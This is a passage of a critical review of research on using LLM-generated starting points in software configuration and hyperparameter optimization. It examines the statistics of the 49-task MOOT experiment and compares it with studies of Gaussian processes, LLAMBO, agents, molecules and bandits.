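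| Method | 24 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LITE | 75% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| LINE | 59% | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| Random sampling | 57% | 77% | 88% | 93% |
| SMAC | 63% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| TPE | 58% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| NSGA-III | 62% | 72% | 83% | 89% |
| DEHB | 40% | 59% | 64% | 69% |

LITE clearly led at 24 labels, but random sampling had caught up by 100. Ganguly and Menzies appear to rank all the budgets together, so LITE's 75% means that 24 labels were often enough to match methods with up to 200. This supports their argument that small budgets can produce good results. It also suggests that many of these tasks are too easy to separate good methods from mediocre ones at larger budgets.

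DEHB's poor results are weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere, because the tables contain only finished measurements and so give DEHB no partial runs to use. Ganguly and Menzies left it out of *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* for this reason.

EZR is not in the preprint. The published version adds a distance-based variant of LITE, which seems to be EZR, and its abstract concludes that the simple methods do "just as well" as SMAC, TPE and DEHB. Srinivasan and Menzies write in *Better Together, in the Right Order* that EZR beat all three, although the abstract's wording better supports a tie. Because of that claimed win, they did not run the three methods again.

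In the later tournament of 20 optimizers, most individual matches ended in a tie, but EZR won overall at 30 and 50 labels. At 100 and 200 labels, EZR lost to SMAC in a semi-final, and the winner was *differential evolution*, which creates a new configuration by adding the scaled difference between two existing ones to a third. EZR is therefore a good baseline for an LLM with 24 labels, but a weaker one with several times as many.

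In *How Low Can You Go?*, Ganguly and Menzies suggest that simple methods do well because software data is clumped. They divided 10,000 rows among 4,096 possible combinations of ranges and found only about 100 in use. However, their algorithm counts a combination only if it contains at least eight rows, twice the number of dimensions. If they applied that rule here, 10,000 rows could fill at most 1,250 combinations, and rows scattered evenly at random would fill only about 15. The low count is therefore weak evidence that a few labels can represent the whole table.

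Neither the preprint nor the tournament includes a Gaussian process model. Ganguly and Menzies chose TPE for the preprint partly because earlier studies had found that it outperformed Gaussian processes. Most of those tests were on other kinds of problems, so they don't settle which method is stronger on the *MOOT* tasks with many variables.

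## The 49-task experiment and the fall in performance above eleven variables

Senthilkumar and Menzies tested LLM warm starts in a paper that first appeared in December 2024, and their tests included Gaussian process models. Their results are the main source of the claim that LLM starts fail on high-dimensional tasks. Later papers repeat the claim in stronger terms, and one gives different figures for the same experiment.

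The experiment used 49 *MOOT* tasks with 3 to 38 input variables and 93 to about 86,000 rows. Every run began with four random measurements, and Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the extra examples for the LLM starts. Senthilkumar and Menzies chose Gemini partly for its price and partly because it could read a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. They set total budgets of 10 to 30 labels and repeated each run 20 times.

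They compared eight methods, ranking them on each task by Chebyshev distance. The table shows how often each one reached the top rank:

| Start | What chose the later measurements | Low (under 6 variables) | Medium (6 to 11) | High (over 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | Exploit | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| LLM | Explore | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| Random | Exploit | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Random | Explore | 0% | 14% | 0% |
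| Random | Gaussian process, upper confidence bound | 45% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | Gaussian process, expected improvement | 45% | 36% | 44% |
| Random | Gaussian process, probability of improvement | 9% | 36% | 39% |
| Random | Random sampling | 36% | 14% | 11% |

The LLM start with the exploit rule was the best method in the low and medium tiers. In the high tier it came fourth, behind all three Gaussian process methods. Senthilkumar and Menzies concluded that LLM starts work best on tasks with a small or moderate number of variables, and that Gaussian processes work best on tasks with many.

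### How strong the two main findings are

The percentages come from small numbers of tasks. They are consistent with totals of 11 low, 14 medium and 18 high tasks, since 27% is 3 out of 11 and 17% is 3 out of 18. The LLM start with exploit therefore reached the top rank on 11 of 11 low, 7 of 14 medium and 6 of 18 high tasks.

The fall from 11 of 11 to 6 of 18 is too large to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, gives a *p*-value of about 0.0004 if the tasks are independent. But the biggest drop, from 100% to 50%, was between the low and medium tiers, at six variables. The further drop from 50% to 33% could easily be due to chance. The LLM start lost its lead above eleven variables partly because the best Gaussian process method improved there from 36% to 50%.

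The Gaussian process's advantage over the LLM start is also less certain than the overall decline. With the upper confidence bound, the Gaussian process reached the top rank on nine high-dimensional tasks and the LLM start on six. Both methods ran on the same tasks, so only tasks where one reached the top rank and the other did not help show which is better. In the case most favourable to the Gaussian process, there were three such tasks and it reached the top rank on all of them. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

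The LLM start beat a random start under the same exploit rule in every tier, by 11 tasks to 3 in the low tier, 7 to 3 in the medium tier and 6 to 3 in the high tier. The high-tier lead is again only three tasks, but the combined lead of 24 to 9 is hard to explain by chance. The LLM's suggestions were therefore still useful on average, and may have been useful above eleven variables too.

These counts don't show how much better the winning configurations were. The only full ranking in the paper is for SS-A, a task with three variables. With 15 labels, the median distance was 0.07 after an LLM start and 0.09 after a random one. With 20 labels, the medians were 0.07 and 0.08. The two methods tied in the statistical test. Results varied less after the LLM start, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 at those budgets, compared with 0.03 after the random start.

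### The missing combination

Because every Gaussian process run began with random rows, the high-tier results have a gap:

| Start | Explore | Exploit | Gaussian process, upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 17% | 33% | not tested |
| Random | 0% | 17% | 50% |

The LLM start and the Gaussian process differ both in their first examples and in how they choose the rest, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In the bottom row, where the start is the same, the Gaussian process reached the top rank on nine tasks and exploit on three. This suggests that the simple learner behind exploit was a weak point in the high tier. Four suggestions from an LLM did not make up for that weakness, but they might still have helped a Gaussian process. That combination was not tested, and it could have been the best method.

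The missing result also can't be estimated by adding the benefit of an LLM start to the Gaussian process's 50%, because that benefit depended heavily on the rule used afterward. In the low tier, the LLM start raised exploit from 3 tasks to 11 but explore only from 0 to 1. Senthilkumar and Menzies suggest that the LLM had already searched the region that explore would investigate, so there was little left to find. But explore also did badly after a random start, so a simpler explanation is that exploring is a poor use of so few measurements.

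Running time could also affect the choice. In a sample of runs, fitting the Gaussian process sometimes took longer than prompting the LLM, and the simple learner was much faster than either. These differences matter little when one measurement takes hours, but more when measurements are quick.

### Tasks, tiers and budgets that don't add up

Senthilkumar and Menzies report 49 tasks, but their tier sizes add up to fewer:

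| Source of the count | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 12 | 14 | 19 | 45 |
| Captions of the results tables | 12 | 16 | 19 | 47 |
| Totals that fit the percentages | 11 | 14 | 18 | 43 |
| List of tasks, sorted by the stated rule | 15 | 17 | 17 | 49 |

At least six tasks therefore seem to be missing from the results, and the paper does not identify them. It also misplaces four tasks with exactly 11 variables, listing one as low and three as high. The captions define high as more than 10 variables instead of more than 11.

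If the high tier's 18 tasks include the three wrongly listed as high, removing them would leave 15. The LLM start's rate in that tier could then be from 20% to 40%, and the Gaussian process's from 40% to 60%. The Gaussian process would probably keep its lead, but the two could tie at 40%.

The high tier also differs from the others in subject and number of objectives. Six of its 17 correctly sorted tasks concern the cost and risk of software projects, and four of those six come from one simulator, XOMO. A method that does badly on one version of XOMO will probably do badly on the others, so these four tasks are weaker evidence than four unrelated ones. The six software project tasks are also the only ones in the set with more than three objectives. The fall in the LLM's results could therefore partly reflect the subject or the number of objectives. In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan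 and Menzies acknowledge a similar problem in their later experiment on the same tasks, where the number of variables is confounded with the subject, the length of the table and the types of variable.

The label budgets are also unclear. One passage gives them as 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, another as 20, 25 and 30, and the SS-A ranking shows 15, 20 and 25. That ranking puts all the budgets into one list, so each method has three chances to reach the top rank. The tier tables have only one rank per method and task, apparently the best of the three. A top rank could therefore mean that a method with 25 labels beat another with 15. On average, the LLM start with exploit used 17 labels when it reached the top rank and the leading Gaussian process used 19, so combining the budgets probably didn't favour either of them much.

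Senthilkumar and Menzies also found no task on which using more than 30 labels gave a significantly better result. In the later comparison of 20 optimizers, however, going from 30 to 200 labels brought large gains. LLM starts and Gaussian processes might rank differently for an engineer who can take 100 measurements.

### One model, and two later claims

The original paper reports results only for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Senthilkumar and Menzies wrote that restrictions made it impossible to compare models. Their later paper, *From Brittle to Robust*, states that the earlier experiments also used GPT-o1, apparently OpenAI's o1, and that it gave similar results in every tier, but the paper gives no figures. If this is right, the fall in performance was not unique to Gemini, but both models are now old.

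They also write that the high-dimensional failure persisted after "feature synthesis", which artificially reduces the number of variables. The original paper doesn't report such a test and instead suggests reducing the number of variables in future research. Both later claims may refer to unpublished runs, but without the results they add little to the evidence.

### A second set of figures

*From Brittle to Robust* (March 2026) also restates the results of the original experiment, labeled as prior results, but many of the numbers are different. In the table, "first" is the original paper and "later" is *From Brittle to Robust*.

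| Method | Low, first | Low, later | Medium, first | Medium, later | High, first | High, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM start, exploit | 100% | 100% | 50% | 64% | 33% | 53% |
| Random start, exploit | 27% | 73% | 21% | 45% | 17% | 47% |
| Gaussian process, upper confidence bound | 45% | 55% | 36% | 64% | 50% | 100% |
| Random sampling | 36% | 36% | 14% | 27% | 11% | 0% |

The changes affect both main findings. In the later figures, the Gaussian process ranks first on every high-tier task, while the LLM start ranks first on about half. The LLM start's advantage over a random start also nearly disappears. The high-tier percentages fit a total of 15 tasks, so the LLM start leads by 8 tasks to 7. In the low tier, its lead shrinks from eight tasks to three.

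Senthilkumar and Menzies do not mention the discrepancy. They describe the percentages as shares of 20 repeats, but 53% and 47% are impossible with 20 repeats and fit 8 and 7 tasks out of 15. The other tiers each fit 11 tasks, for a total of 37. The two papers leave room for several explanations, and more than one may be right:

- *Different rivals.* The later tables leave out two of the Gaussian process methods and the LLM start with explore, and add a separate entry for TPE. With fewer methods in the list, the statistical procedure often makes fewer cuts, so more methods share the top rank.
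- *Different tasks.* The high tier seems to have shrunk from 18 tasks to 15. If the 15 all come from the original 18, this alone could raise the Gaussian process from 50% to 60% at most.
- *Different budgets.* The original ranking for SS-A contains 25 entries, because it lists each method at three budgets. *From Brittle to Robust* gives its main results at 20 labels. If the restated results also use a single budget, each list would have only seven entries.
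- *New runs.* The separate entry for TPE does not appear in the original results, so Senthilkumar and Menzies must have done some further work on them. If the original Gaussian process scores came from one run copied 20 times, as may have happened on SS-A, fresh runs could give very different ranks.

A method's count can fall when it is compared with different methods, even if its scores stay the same, as the eleventh method in the later comparison by Srinivasan and Menzies showed. In *From Brittle to Robust*, the Gaussian process falls from 100% to 68% in the high tier when SynthCore replaces the single-prompt LLM start. The set of tasks also seems to change, so SynthCore may not be the only cause.

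Fewer rivals would explain why most of the rates rose, but not why random sampling fell to zero in the high tier. The Gaussian process's rate also doubled, which is a very large change. The original figures are safer to use because they come with a fuller description of the methods, but their problems with tiers and repeats remain. Both sets show a Gaussian process ahead of the LLM start above eleven variables, but they differ on the size of that lead and on whether the LLM start was much better than a random one.

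### "Barrier" and "collapse"

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) call the result a "dimensional barrier" in *Beyond the Prompt*, a plan for a follow-up study. They write that performance "collapses" above 11 variables, where LLM starts often do worse than random sampling.

The word "barrier" suggests that performance drops sharply at a particular number of variables. The experiment could not find such a point because it reports results only for three broad tiers. In the original figures, the largest fall comes between the low and medium tiers. Plotting each task's result against its number of variables would show whether there is a threshold or a gradual decline.

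The drop from 100% to 33% in top ranks can fairly be called a "collapse", but the quality of the configurations the method found did not necessarily collapse. A method can lose the top rank because a rival improves, or because its own result falls just short of a tie. The original paper doesn't report average distances for each tier, so it doesn't show how much worse the LLM's final configurations became.

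The comparison with random sampling has the least support. In the original high-tier results, the LLM start with exploit reached the top rank on six tasks and one of the top three ranks on 11, compared with two and four for random sampling. In the later figures, random sampling has no top ranks. It may still have won on some tasks, since the tables don't compare the two methods task by task, but the totals strongly favor the LLM start.

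Other descriptions are also too strong. Srinivasan and Menzies write that Bayesian methods "dominate" high-dimensional problems, but in the original figures the best of these methods missed the top rank on half of the tasks. In *From Brittle to Robust*, Senthilkumar and Menzies call LLMs "only half as good" as the Gaussian process. The phrase compares how often each reached the top rank, 53% for LLMs and 100% for the Gaussian process, not the quality of the configurations.

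By July 2026, Srinivasan and Menzies had concluded in *Better Together, in the Right Order* that the literature was too pessimistic. They list the original result among several conflicting verdicts, summarizing it as "useful only on small problems". In their tests on 105 tasks, a single-prompt LLM start reached the top rank on 74%, compared with 71% for EZR. They did not break these results down by number of variables or include a Gaussian process.

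### The same tasks with a newer model

In November 2026, Srinivasan and Menzies published results for the single-prompt start on the same 49 tasks, this time sorted correctly into tiers of 15, 17 and 17. They used GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download, and allowed 24 labels per run. These are the results for three of their ten methods:

| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
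| Single-prompt LLM start | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |
| EZR | 10 of 15 (67%) | 13 of 17 (76%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Random sampling | 8 of 15 (53%) | 9 of 17 (53%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |

The LLM start's rate did not fall as the number of variables rose, but its lead over EZR in the high tier was only two tasks, too few to show that the LLM helped there.

The new model may have handled many variables better, but the competing methods also changed. Seven of the ten methods used some kind of LLM start. If all seven became worse on tasks with many variables, they could still tie with one another, and the counts would not show most of the decline. A strong competing method that didn't use an LLM would help to reveal it.

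In *Beyond the Prompt*, Srinivasan and Menzies planned to include a Gaussian process with the upper confidence bound, which they called the state of the art for these high-dimensional tasks, but the November paper does not include it. A modern LLM start may now match a Gaussian process above eleven variables, but we won't know until someone runs both on the same tasks with the same budget.

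## LLM starting points in hyperparameter search, molecule discovery and recommendation

The 49-task software experiment did not test a Gaussian process that started with an LLM's examples, but a study of machine-learning programs had done so ten months earlier. These programs have *hyperparameters*, settings such as the maximum depth of a decision tree, which someone must choose before training. Each measurement requires training the program and checking its accuracy, so the search resembles the search for a fast server configuration. The settings also have familiar names, and LLMs' training data probably includes a great deal of advice about them.

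### LLAMBO and its three parts

Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, introduced LLAMBO, a method in which GPT-3.5 does three jobs:

- *First guesses.* The LLM reads a description of the program and the data, and proposes five configurations before anyone has measured anything.
- *Prediction.* The LLM reads the measured configurations as text and predicts the score of a new one. It does this ten times with the examples in different orders, and the spread of its answers serves as the uncertainty.
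- *Candidates.* The LLM reads the measured configurations and a target score, and proposes a configuration that might reach the target.

If lower scores are better, the target is best − α × (worst − best). If the error rates so far range from 10% to 50%, an α of −0.1, the value in the full runs, sets the target at a configuration with 14% errors. An α of 0.01 sets it at 9.6%, slightly better than anything measured.

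Liu and colleagues tested an LLM's first five guesses on five random-forest tasks with six hyperparameters each. A Gaussian process or TPE then guided the rest of each 25-trial search. The LLM's guesses led to better configurations than random points or two designs that spread points evenly. The advantage was largest in the first five trials and lasted to the end. Starting with an LLM's guesses can therefore help a Gaussian process, at least with six variables.

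The other two parts also helped, again mostly when there were few measurements. Both did worse when the researchers removed the task description and renamed the hyperparameters *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> and so on, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from the LLM's knowledge of the names. The software experiments did not include this renaming test.

In the full runs, LLAMBO and its rivals all started from the same five random points. LLAMBO had the best average result, so its first guesses can't explain that win. The table shows average ranks among ten methods on the public datasets, where lower is better:

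| Program being tuned | Hyperparameters | LLAMBO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 2 | 3.62 | 4.74 |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 4.82 | 4.64 |
| Decision tree | 6 | 2.02 | 3.66 |
| Random forest | 6 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| Neural network | 8 | 5.06 | 4.40 |

LLAMBO did worst on the neural network, which had the most hyperparameters, but this is weak evidence that it does worse as the number of hyperparameters grows. It ranked first on the same network on private and synthetic datasets, and it did poorly on the support vector machine, which had only three hyperparameters, on both sets of data.

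*Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) repeated Liu and colleagues' work with Llama 3.1 70B. The model's first guesses and candidates helped again. Its predictions were less accurate than SMAC's and its uncertainty estimates were worse than the Gaussian process's, whereas Liu and colleagues had found GPT-3.5 more accurate than both. Smaller models, including one with 27 billion parameters, gave unstable or invalid predictions.

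### How much of the head start is the default setting

Random points are a weak rival, because most programs come with sensible default settings. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, measured how much of an LLM's lead remains when its rivals get the same default. They tuned classifiers on eight tables of data, with five repeats, and the search included the choice among four kinds of classifier. The LLM method first measured a fixed default, a random forest with 100 trees. Claude Haiku then proposed one configuration at a time. The table shows average accuracy on held-back parts of the training data, by number of measurements:

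| Method | 1 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Default, then LLM | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |
| Random search | 83.7% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Gaussian process | 86.3% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

The LLM method started from the default settings and led random search by five points after one measurement, before the LLM had proposed anything. Claude's proposals then added 0.40 points but made no difference to accuracy on fresh test data. When random search also started from the default settings, the LLM method led by 0.20 points after two measurements, had lost its lead by the fifth, and was 0.37 points behind by the twelfth.

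On most of the tables, all methods scored within about a point of one another on test data. The exception was a task with four types of vehicle, where random search reached 82.4% and the LLM method stayed near the default at 73.3%. Extending that search from 12 to 40 measurements did not help.

This doesn't refute LLAMBO, whose LLM proposed its own first five configurations without a default to work from. But Liu and colleagues compared those configurations with random and evenly spread points, not with the default. Every run in the 49-task software experiment also began with random rows. An engineer whose server already has reasonable settings may gain less from starting with an LLM's suggestions than either experiment suggests.

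### A task with 14 hyperparameters

The LLAMBO tasks all have fewer than eleven variables, the dividing line in the software experiments. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 hyperparameters of a small language model. Every method had 24 hours of training time, with three repeats, and started from the same default, which scored about 0.991. The score measures how poorly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better. The LLM is Qwen3.5 27B unless the table names another.

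| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| LLAMBO | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLM proposing every trial | 0.9904 | 1% |

CMA-ES draws configurations from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the ones that perform well. Centaur, the paper's method, gives an LLM the state of that distribution on 30% of trials and lets it replace the configuration CMA-ES proposed. When Centaur uses Qwen, its lead over TPE is too small to support much of a conclusion from three repeats.

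The LLM that proposed every trial made tiny changes and barely improved on the default, much as Claude did on the vehicle task. LLAMBO varied its proposals widely but chose settings that needed too much memory almost as often as random search did. Letting Qwen edit the training code, instead of choosing from the 14 settings, improved its score from 0.9904 to 0.9814. Claude Opus 4.6 also edited the code and reached 0.9770, about the same as TPE.

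The number of variables may not explain why LLAMBO worked in the earlier tests, which had up to eight, but failed in Ferreira and colleagues' test, which had 14. Ferreira and colleagues also used a different LLM, a single task and hundreds of trials instead of 25, and the memory failures had no equivalent in the earlier tests. They never varied the number of hyperparameters, so any of these differences could explain the result.

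### Problems of increasing size

Other researchers did vary the size of the problem, using mathematical problems instead of real software. An early example is OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). OPRO shows an LLM the best solutions so far, sorted by score, and prompts it for better ones. It then scores the new solutions, adds them to the list and repeats the process. Srinivasan and Menzies later adapted this loop to tables of software measurements.

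GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both found the two numbers, slope and intercept, that define the right line through a set of points. Yang and colleagues then asked for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, with five problems for each number of cities. The table shows how much longer the average route was than the shortest possible one. Farthest insertion is a simple classical rule that builds a route by adding one city at a time.

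| Cities | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Farthest insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 11.0% | 133.0% | 9.8% |

Both LLMs did better than the simple rule on small problems and worse on larger ones. At 50 cities, though, the gap between GPT-4 and the rule is well within the variation between problems. The gap between the two LLMs changed more, from none at ten cities to a very large one at 50.

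Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the True Potential*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini on the sphere, a bowl-shaped function, and raised the number of variables from 16 to 256. All three models got worse as variables were added. GPT-3.5's score became more than ten times as bad between 16 and 64 variables. If the function is the usual sum of squares, quadrupling the number of variables would by itself make the score four times as bad, so the typical error in each variable grew by a factor of roughly 1.6 or more. GPT-3.5 failed completely at 128 variables. GPT-4 reached 128 but could go no further, because the list of past solutions no longer fitted in its prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts, so that particular limit is now higher.

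Srinivasan and Menzies cite the paper as finding that LLMs used alone are no better than conventional heuristics. That goes beyond the sphere test, which compares the three LLMs only with one another. Huang and colleagues also noticed that LLMs tend to guess zero for every variable, which is the right answer for an unmodified sphere, so they moved the answer slightly to make that guess wrong. An earlier paper, Guo and Tsai's *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model* (2023), also reported that LLMs did well on small problems and that the number of dimensions strongly affected the results.

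A cleaner comparison uses newer models. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, tested GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro against CMA-ES with 50 trials each. The LLM saw only the allowed range of each variable and the results of its earlier proposals. Two of the problem sets came from BBOB, a standard collection of test functions, and differed in the number of variables. These are the average numbers of wins for the three models:

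| Problems | Variables | LLM wins | CMA-ES wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas | 2 | 82 | 18 |
| Physical systems | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| BBOB | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| BBOB | 5 | 13 | 35 |

The LLMs' share of wins on BBOB fell from 54% with two variables to 27% with five. All three models won less often, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro declined the least, from 26 wins to 16. This decline begins far below eleven variables, which is another reason to doubt that eleven is a general barrier.

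The kind of problem mattered even more. When all the problems had two variables, the LLMs won 82% of the time on random formulas and 40% on physical systems. Redko and colleagues explain that the formulas have many good points, so a greedy search soon finds one, while the physical systems have isolated optima. If a set of tasks mixes the two kinds unevenly across its size groups, it could easily show a false effect of size or hide a real one.

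### Agents that write their own analysis

All these LLMs had to produce the next configuration directly. An *agent* can first run programs, examine the earlier results and fit its own models. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The scores below give 70% weight to the quality of the best configuration throughout the search and 30% to its quality at the end. Higher scores are better. TuRBO is a classical method that fits Gaussian process models within small, promising regions.

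| Task | LLM proposing directly | Agent | Gaussian process | TuRBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBOB functions | 0.460 | 0.661 | 0.497 | 0.592 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.519 | 0.554 | 0.432 | 0.387 |
| Database settings | 0.388 | 0.525 | 0.531 | 0.660 |
| Chip layout | 0.465 | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.438 |

On the BBOB functions, the same LLM did worse than a Gaussian process until it could run code, and then did better. The poor results of LLMs on purely numerical problems are therefore weak evidence of how well agents that can run code would perform.

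The agent lost to TuRBO on database settings, the category closest to the software experiments. In a separate test of seven recent LLMs on one database task, GPT-6 Astra beat a Gaussian process and the other six scored below it. The paper's database results come from a model trained on past measurements instead of a live database, which may favour methods that also fit a model.

Chen and colleagues also tested an agent as a warm start. The agent made the early choices, then a classical method took over for the rest of the budget:

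| Later search | Without the agent's start | With the agent's start |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.451 | 0.524 |
| TuRBO | 0.475 | 0.570 |

An agent that kept control to the end scored 0.569, so handing over to TuRBO did not lower the score. The handover is close to the combination that the 49-task software experiment left out, and it worked well. Part of the gain may come from the scoring method, since good early choices raise the average even if the final configuration is no better. The agent could also use each result to choose the next point, whereas the warm-start configurations in the software experiment were all generated in one call.

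The agent also scored higher when it could see what the task and its variables were, with its average on six real-world tasks rising from 0.465 to 0.595. Adding further domain knowledge lowered the average to 0.569. Three invented problems had 12 variables, only four of which affected the result. Telling the agent the right four and the local shape of the function raised its score on these problems from 0.685 to 0.872. Naming the wrong variables left the score almost unchanged, at 0.682.

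### Molecules

A chemist searching for a better drug or battery material also has a vast number of options and can test only a few. The variables are harder to count here, because a molecule is a structure, not a list of settings. One common description, the *fingerprint*, uses a thousand or more yes-or-no entries to record which small fragments a molecule contains.

An LLM can describe molecules to a search algorithm instead of proposing them. A program feeds a molecule's written formula into the LLM and uses the numbers the model computes internally as inputs to a Bayesian optimizer, such as one built on a Gaussian process. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery* and found that LLMs could speed up the search, but only if they had been trained on chemical data, not just ordinary text. A model that has never learned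 chemistry may give very different molecules similar numbers, which misleads a Gaussian process.

General-purpose LLMs now do much better when they propose the molecules themselves. Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek scored 0.565 on the GuacaMol collection of design tasks when it proposed molecules directly, while the agent scored 0.840 and also beat the specialized molecular methods. On a single GuacaMol task, six of the seven LLMs scored between 0.814 and 0.823, while the Gaussian process scored 0.343. The seventh LLM, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.642, although it was the best model overall.

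GuacaMol has been public since 2019, and its scores are computed by a program, not measured in a laboratory. Six models from different families reached almost the same score. They may all have found the same few molecules, perhaps helped by material about the tasks in their training data. A new target, measured in a laboratory, would be a harder test of their ability in chemistry.

The two papers use the LLM for different tasks, so the later one does not refute the earlier one. An LLM may be able to suggest a promising molecule even if its internal representations are a poor basis for a Gaussian process.

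### Recommendation

A news site that must choose one of several headlines for each visitor has a *bandit* problem. It learns only whether the visitor clicked on the headline it showed, not whether another would have done better. In a *contextual* bandit, the choice also depends on what the site knows about the visitor. *Regret* is the number of clicks lost compared with always showing the best headline. Most of it comes early, before the site has learned which headlines work.

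Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, use an LLM to reduce those early losses:

1. Describe a range of imaginary users to the LLM and ask which options each would prefer.
2. Turn the answers into a training set of users, options and simulated rewards.
3. Train the bandit on this set before any real user arrives.
4. Let it continue learning from real users in the usual way.

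This start lowered regret in both of the paper's experiments. One experiment used choices that real people had made in a survey. In the other, an LLM also simulated the users, which makes the result less convincing because the two LLMs may share the same mistaken idea of what people like.

The LLM's answers here are labels, so any mistakes enter the bandit's training data. As in other labelling tasks, random errors shrink the measured difference between two headlines but usually leave the better one ahead.

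Consistent errors do more harm. Suppose that real visitors click on headline A 10% of the time and on B 20% of the time, while the LLM's simulated visitors click on A 30% of the time and on B 20%. A simple bandit that starts with data from 500 simulated visitors for each headline will show A first. It will show A to about 500 real visitors before its estimate for A falls below 20%, losing about 50 clicks. With 50 simulated visitors per headline, it switches after about 50 real ones and loses about five clicks. More simulated preferences therefore make a wrong start worse unless the bandit weights them less than real ones.

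### Which studies changed the number of variables on purpose

Yang et al., Huang et al. and Redko et al. each found that LLMs did worse when problems were made larger and the rest of the test stayed much the same. Redko et al. also found that LLMs' performance worsened relative to a good classical method as problems grew. But in these tests the LLM ran the whole search, and it couldn't use names like "memory limit" or "tree depth" as clues.

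In the other studies, the number of variables differs only because the tasks differ. LLAMBO's tasks have two to eight hyperparameters because the five programs have different settings, and Ferreira and colleagues have 14 because their script contained that many. Chen and colleagues compare domains, not sizes. The software experiments sort existing tasks into tiers, so the subject changes along with the number of variables. This also applies to the November 2026 results, in which Srinivasan and Menzies found no fall for the single-prompt start.

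A direct test of LLM starting points would use a single system with, say, 30 named options. Researchers would fix 25 of them at their defaults and search over the other five, then repeat the search with 10, 20 and all 30 free. They would run each search once from the LLM's suggestions, once from random points and once from the default, using the same Gaussian process to choose later points.

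## Why performance falls as variables are added

In the original 49-task experiment, the LLM start reached the top rank on every task with fewer than six variables and on a third of those with more than eleven. Adding variables could cause such a fall in several ways. Each of these explanations predicts that a different change would help:

| Possible cause | What should reduce the fall |
|---|---|
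| Too few examples to show which variables matter | More labelled rows in the prompt |
| Too little relevant text in the LLM's training data | Familiar tasks, or documentation in the prompt |
| Weak reasoning about numbers | Letting the LLM run code |
| Proposals that break rules the LLM can state | Checking each proposal separately |
| Scores copied from a distant recorded row | Measuring the proposals directly |

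The drop in performance may have more than one cause. The November 2026 results on the same tasks showed no drop, so some of these causes may matter less with newer models.

### False leads in four examples

The single-prompt warm start shows the LLM two "best" configurations and two from the "rest". An option that makes the software fast should be on in both of the best configurations and off in the other two. But an option that does nothing can also separate the two groups by chance. If it is equally likely to be on or off in each configuration, there are 16 equally likely patterns. Two of them separate the groups perfectly (on in the best and off in the rest, or the reverse), so the chance that a useless option looks informative is 1/8.

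| Irrelevant yes-or-no variables | Average number of false leads | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 49% |
| 11 | 1.4 | 77% |
| 23 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 38 | 4.8 | 99% |

Numerical settings are more likely to mislead. If all four values differ, an irrelevant setting has a one-in-three chance of being either higher in both of the best rows than in the other two, or lower in both. On average, 23 such settings would produce nearly eight false leads. In the stream-processing example, all three variables, including the number of counters, separated the two best rows from the other two. Yet row F has the most counters and is among the slowest.

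A few more examples should solve most of this problem. With four best and four other rows, the chance of a false lead from a yes-or-no variable falls to 1/128, so 38 irrelevant variables produce only 0.3 false leads on average. Senthilkumar and Menzies tried adding examples while developing SynthCore, and write that it did not bring the improvement they wanted. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests the LLM could not make full use of the extra rows.

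Ranking the variables with a statistical formula does not avoid the problem if the formula uses the same four rows. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Srinivasan and Menzies planned to rank variables by three measures of importance, including a rank correlation, and then have the LLM optimize the top-ranked variables first. An irrelevant numerical variable has a 1/12 chance of putting four rows in exactly the same order as their scores, or exactly the reverse. Among 23 such variables, about two would look perfectly correlated with the scores. The November paper does not include this ranking method.

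### What the names contribute

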